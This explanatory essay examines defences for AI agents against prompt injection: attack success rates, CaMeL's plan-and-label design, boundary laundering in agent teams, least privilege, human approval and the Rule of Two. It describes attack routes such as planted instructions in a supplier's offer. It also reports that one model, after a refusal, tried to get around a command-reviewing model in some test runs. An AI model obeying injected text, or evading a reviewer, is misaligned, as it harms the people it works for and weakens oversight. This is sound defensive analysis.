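Results also depend on the agent's task. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have covered very few situations.

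Newer models do better. The next table combines the two latest sets of figures. The first four rows come from Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5, quoted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Model | Test | Published by | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Anthropic | 1, then 15 | 0.2%, then 2.0% |
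| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | Anthropic | 1, then 15 | 0.5%, then 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan | Anthropic | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | Anthropic | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | OpenAI | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | OpenAI | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | OpenAI | 1 | 0.21% |

Astra's 8.5% can't be reliably compared with Opus 5's 2.0%, because GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both documents with different results, 20.0% and 27.0%. The two companies may have used different attacks or settings. Each document is useful mainly for comparing the models it covers.

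OpenAI's own test produced a much lower rate than Gray Swan's. A 0.21% chance per attempt would give about 3% over 15 independent attempts, compared with Gray Swan's estimate of 8.5%. One likely reason is that OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, the same automated attacker it uses to train them. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside OpenAI, but they probably weren't written with Astra in mind. OpenAI describes them as 1,810 attacks selected from contests held in the first months of 2026, well before Astra's release. They are therefore still a fixed set by the standard of Nasr and colleagues.

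Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September 2026, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some situations. Companies often run routine work on smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's bigger models against adaptive attackers but was weaker on the Gray Swan test, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen.

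The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic chose the scenarios, and they are not a random sample of what a browser agent meets. Even if they were, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. The result is still impressive, because the company's browser agents did much worse a year earlier. Anthropic had measured that 8.0% of all attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% with improved safeguards, when an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment.

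Governments play a small part in producing these figures. The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan developed one of the benchmarks that Anthropic used for Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat, but Anthropic published the results in its own document.

At a 0.2% success rate, the dishonest supplier, who wants one company's contracts and can send perhaps a dozen offers a year, is unlikely to succeed. A criminal who sends one message to 10,000 companies could expect about 20 successes, if those attacks worked as well outside the test. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, says that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because the attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. He therefore looks for protection that still works when the attacker has fooled the model.

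### CaMeL: a plan made before anyone opens the offer

In 2023 Willison proposed a design that uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and plans the work, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* extended this idea with CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning").

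Suppose the buyer asks the purchasing agent to compare the new offer with the current Northgate contract for the same part and to send the supplier a reply. The privileged model turns this request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program is the plan, and separate software called an interpreter carries it out. The interpreter also attaches two labels to every value. One records where the value came from, and the other records who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

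| Step in the plan | What happens | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the offer | The interpreter fetches it without showing it to the privileged model | Purchasing staff, the supplier |
| 2. Extract the price and delivery date | The quarantined model reads the offer and returns a number and a date | Purchasing staff, the supplier |
| 3. Open the current contract | The interpreter fetches the contract named in the request | Purchasing staff, Northgate |
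| 4. Draft a reply | The quarantined model compares the terms and writes the text | Purchasing staff only |
| 5. Send the reply | A policy checks the recipient against the labels | The supplier is not on the list, so the message needs approval |

The planted paragraph in the offer contains a request for rivals' prices. The privileged model never reads it, so the plan contains no step that searches the archive. The quarantined model does read it and may well follow it, but in step 2 that model can return only a number and a date. The greatest risk is in step 4, where the quarantined model writes free text with Northgate's terms in its input and could include them in the reply.

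The labels are there for that case. If the software computes a value $v$ from values $u_1,\dots,u_n$, a cautious policy lets someone read $v$ only if they may read all of its ingredients:

$$R(v)=R(u_1)\cap\dots\cap R(u_n).$$

The reply uses information from both the offer and Northgate's contract, so only purchasing staff may read it. Before the mail tool runs, the system applies the policy to the recipient, the text and the labels. The supplier is not a permitted reader, so the system blocks the message or asks the buyer whether to send it.

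Labels also fix a flaw in the original two-model design. Suppose the buyer had asked the agent to send a summary to a colleague whose address was in the offer. The plan would be correct, but the quarantined model would have to extract the address, and the supplier could make that model return a different one. CaMeL labels the address as coming from an outsider and can require approval before using it.

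In this example, the cautious policy would also stop an honest reply saying only that the offer is too expensive, because that reply depends on Northgate's contract too. The company could make an exception for short verdicts of this kind, but someone would have to think of it, write it and maintain it.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the guarantee as control-flow integrity, a term from software security. An agent has this property if every run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as its tool descriptions.

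An ordinary agent chooses each action in the light of the whole history, $a_t\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid h_t)$, and the history includes whatever the supplier wrote. With CaMeL, the model chooses a program $P$ once, from the request $g$ and the tool descriptions $d$, and the program chooses the actions:

$$P\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid g,d),\qquad a_t=P(o_1,\dots,o_t).$$

The observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$ can still affect which path the program takes, but they can't add a new one. This holds however persuasive the planted text is, because the model with access to the tools never reads it. Adaptive attackers therefore can't improve on a failed injection by rewording it, which is why CaMeL belongs in a different group from the 12 defences above. CaMeL was not among those 12, and five of its designers helped write *The Attacker Moves Second*.

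The CaMeL paper says the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the simulated office with injected attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extended AgentDojo to teams of agents, found that attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. They switched off CaMeL's data policies, so the low rate comes from the fixed plans alone.

### What it misses

CaMeL does not check whether what the supplier says is true. If the supplier promises delivery in five days but knows it will take thirty, the quarantined model returns "five days" in the correct form, CaMeL correctly labels it as the supplier's, and the comparison favours the wrong offer. Similarly, an operations agent could follow its plan exactly and still report a false diagnosis that an attacker planted in the server logs.

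False data does more damage when the plan branches on it. Suppose the buyer had asked the agent to cancel Northgate's next order if the new offer was cheaper. The supplier making the offer could then trigger the cancellation by quoting a price it does not intend to honour. Control-flow integrity would still hold, because the plan allowed for the cancellation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this branch steering.

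*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also shows why such agents are harder to protect. In AgentDojo, the average plan has only 4.9 tool calls, because the tasks are simple and few situations can arise. But a planner that can't look at the screen has to guess in advance which windows and messages will appear and write a branch for each. Every extra branch gives an attacker another path to choose from. The paper tests redundant checks against this attack, called branch steering, and finds that planner quality matters most for how much work gets done.

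Tool descriptions are another gap, because the formal definition counts them as trusted and the privileged model has to read them to write a plan. A poisoned description from the supplier's delivery-tracking server would reach the one model that CaMeL is supposed to protect, so a company that uses CaMeL still has to review its tools.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to the choice of Python because features such as exceptions, which make a program jump elsewhere when something goes wrong, make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

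### When one CaMeL agent asks another

The guarantee covers one agent and does not carry over to a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, an agent that reads a database, and an agent that sends email and Slack messages. The user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

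The attack did not change how the first two agents behaved, because neither planning model received the database entry. The orchestrator then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treats requests from the orchestrator as coming from its user, so its planning model treated the planted instruction as a trusted order and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It would also defeat the divided purchasing department, where the reading agent passes requests to the contracts agent.

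They also argue that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if even one of its tools returns untrusted data. Protecting each agent still helps against attacks that must take over a particular agent. An older attack on a database agent failed in all five trials.

The 0.2% result on their benchmark shows that the agents resisted nearly all of its attacks, but they remained open to a separate attack designed to exploit the gap between them. A fixed test set had again missed a weakness, this time in a defence whose guarantee for a single agent is sound.

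The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries plain-language instructions that come only from trusted sources. The other carries labelled untrusted values, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. This design cut the attack success rate to 0.0%, but agents also completed fewer tasks because of it. That loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones.

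### What the protection costs

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that CaMeL used the most tokens. On the median task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. The paper's own filter, which cleans tool results before the agent sees them, used about half as many input tokens as the unprotected agent. The paper claims that its filter provides similar or better security, but a benchmark score for a filter is weaker evidence of security than a restriction on what the agent can do.

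Simpler restrictions can add very little overhead. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) finds that handwritten policies add almost no tokens, and that hiding irrelevant tools from the agent can reduce token use. Checking every tool call with another language model adds many tokens.

The work CaMeL requires of people is harder to measure. Users or administrators have to specify its policies and keep them up to date, and this is the part of CaMeL that worries Willison most. After two decades in application security, he still finds Amazon's permission system difficult.

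### Least privilege

Least privilege is the old rule that a program should have only the rights its current task requires. It limits what a successful attack can expose, though it doesn't make the model harder to fool. If the purchasing agent is comparing one part, it needs only one contract. Suppose the archive holds 400 contracts and an injection fools the agent in 2% of runs. An attack that takes everything within reach then exposes an average of eight contracts per run if the agent can open the whole archive, compared with 0.02 if it can open only one contract.

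The restriction has to exist outside the model. Many companies write rules such as "never email contracts" into the agent's instruction files, but the model may not follow them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research that found no matching technical control for 84% to 96% of the security rules in such files. It also cites a test in which software that condensed long conversations kept an average of only 17% of the users' restrictions, so a rule that exists only as text can disappear mid-task without any attack.

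Least privilege complements CaMeL. A fixed permission to send email applies to every message, so a sandbox that allows email can't distinguish a legitimate reply from one that contains Northgate's prices. CaMeL can make that distinction because its labels stay attached to the prices when they are included in a message.

### Human approval

A person who checks each important action can catch things that no policy anticipated. OpenAI tested a weaker version of this, in which instructions tell the model when to stop and ask. The tests placed agents in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted unintended outcomes:

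| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without and with the policy | GPT-6 Astra, without and with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model a lot and the newer one only a little, and it did not reduce data leaks. It also relies on the model to decide when to ask for approval, and a model that the attacker has deceived may not ask. Approval is more reliable when the software requires it for certain tools, whatever the model decides. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that the record of an approval should be kept where the agent can't alter it or use it twice.

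The reviewer is the other weak point. A buyer who approves 50 routine messages a day sees about 11,000 in a working year, and a bad one will look much like the rest. Willison describes users who end up approving everything, and mentions a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Some developers now use software for part of the checking. OpenAI's Codex has a second model that reviews certain commands before they run, and Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has added a classifier that screens coding agents' actions. These reviewers avoid the problem of human fatigue, but they are also models, and an attacker can adapt to them. The agent itself may also try to get around a reviewer. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around Codex's reviewer in 5% of test runs, mostly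 by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Having a person approve every action is impractical, so a company needs a way to decide when to require approval. Meta proposed the "Agents Rule of Two" for this in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent.

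The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property is broader and also covers an agent that copies false bank details into a payment, because a payment changes something. The purchasing agent has all three properties, so it would need supervision, or the company could divide the work so that the agent reading offers can't open the archive. Given Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment, this division protects the company only if the first agent's text can't reach the second as an instruction.

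The rule is easy to apply, but it can make an agent seem safer than it is, because the person applying it has to know what counts as sensitive. Someone quickly reviewing Cline's triage agent might have concluded that it lacked the second property, since it had direct access to so little. But an attacker could reach the publishing keys through a shared cache that nobody had considered sensitive.

### Can an agent have a parameterised query?

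David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever have a fix like the one for SQL injection, and advises companies to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

Advocates of secure design accept the premise. Willison writes that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one kind of text while safely processing another. But these advocates are more hopeful about the system around the model. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, calls CaMeL an important advance and quotes a description of it as treating language models as untrusted components inside a secure framework. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper by 11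 authors from companies and universities that gives up more flexibility. Its designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks in order to protect against injected instructions.

The two positions are more alike than they sound. CaMeL's plan works roughly like a parameterised database query, but for tool calls. The program fixes the commands first, and the supplier's data can only fill in values. CaMeL also offers a way to follow David C's rule about privileges and still make the comparison. The purchasing system can keep its access to the archive when the offer arrives, because the model that reads the offer never had that access.

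CaMeL differs from a database in how it fills the gaps. A database stores the customer's text exactly as typed, but CaMeL has to use a language model to read the offer, and the supplier can influence the result. David C is right about that model, and no plan or label changes that. If the price in the offer decides a large order, the company still has to check it against something other than the offer, such as a signed quotation that commits the supplier to that price.
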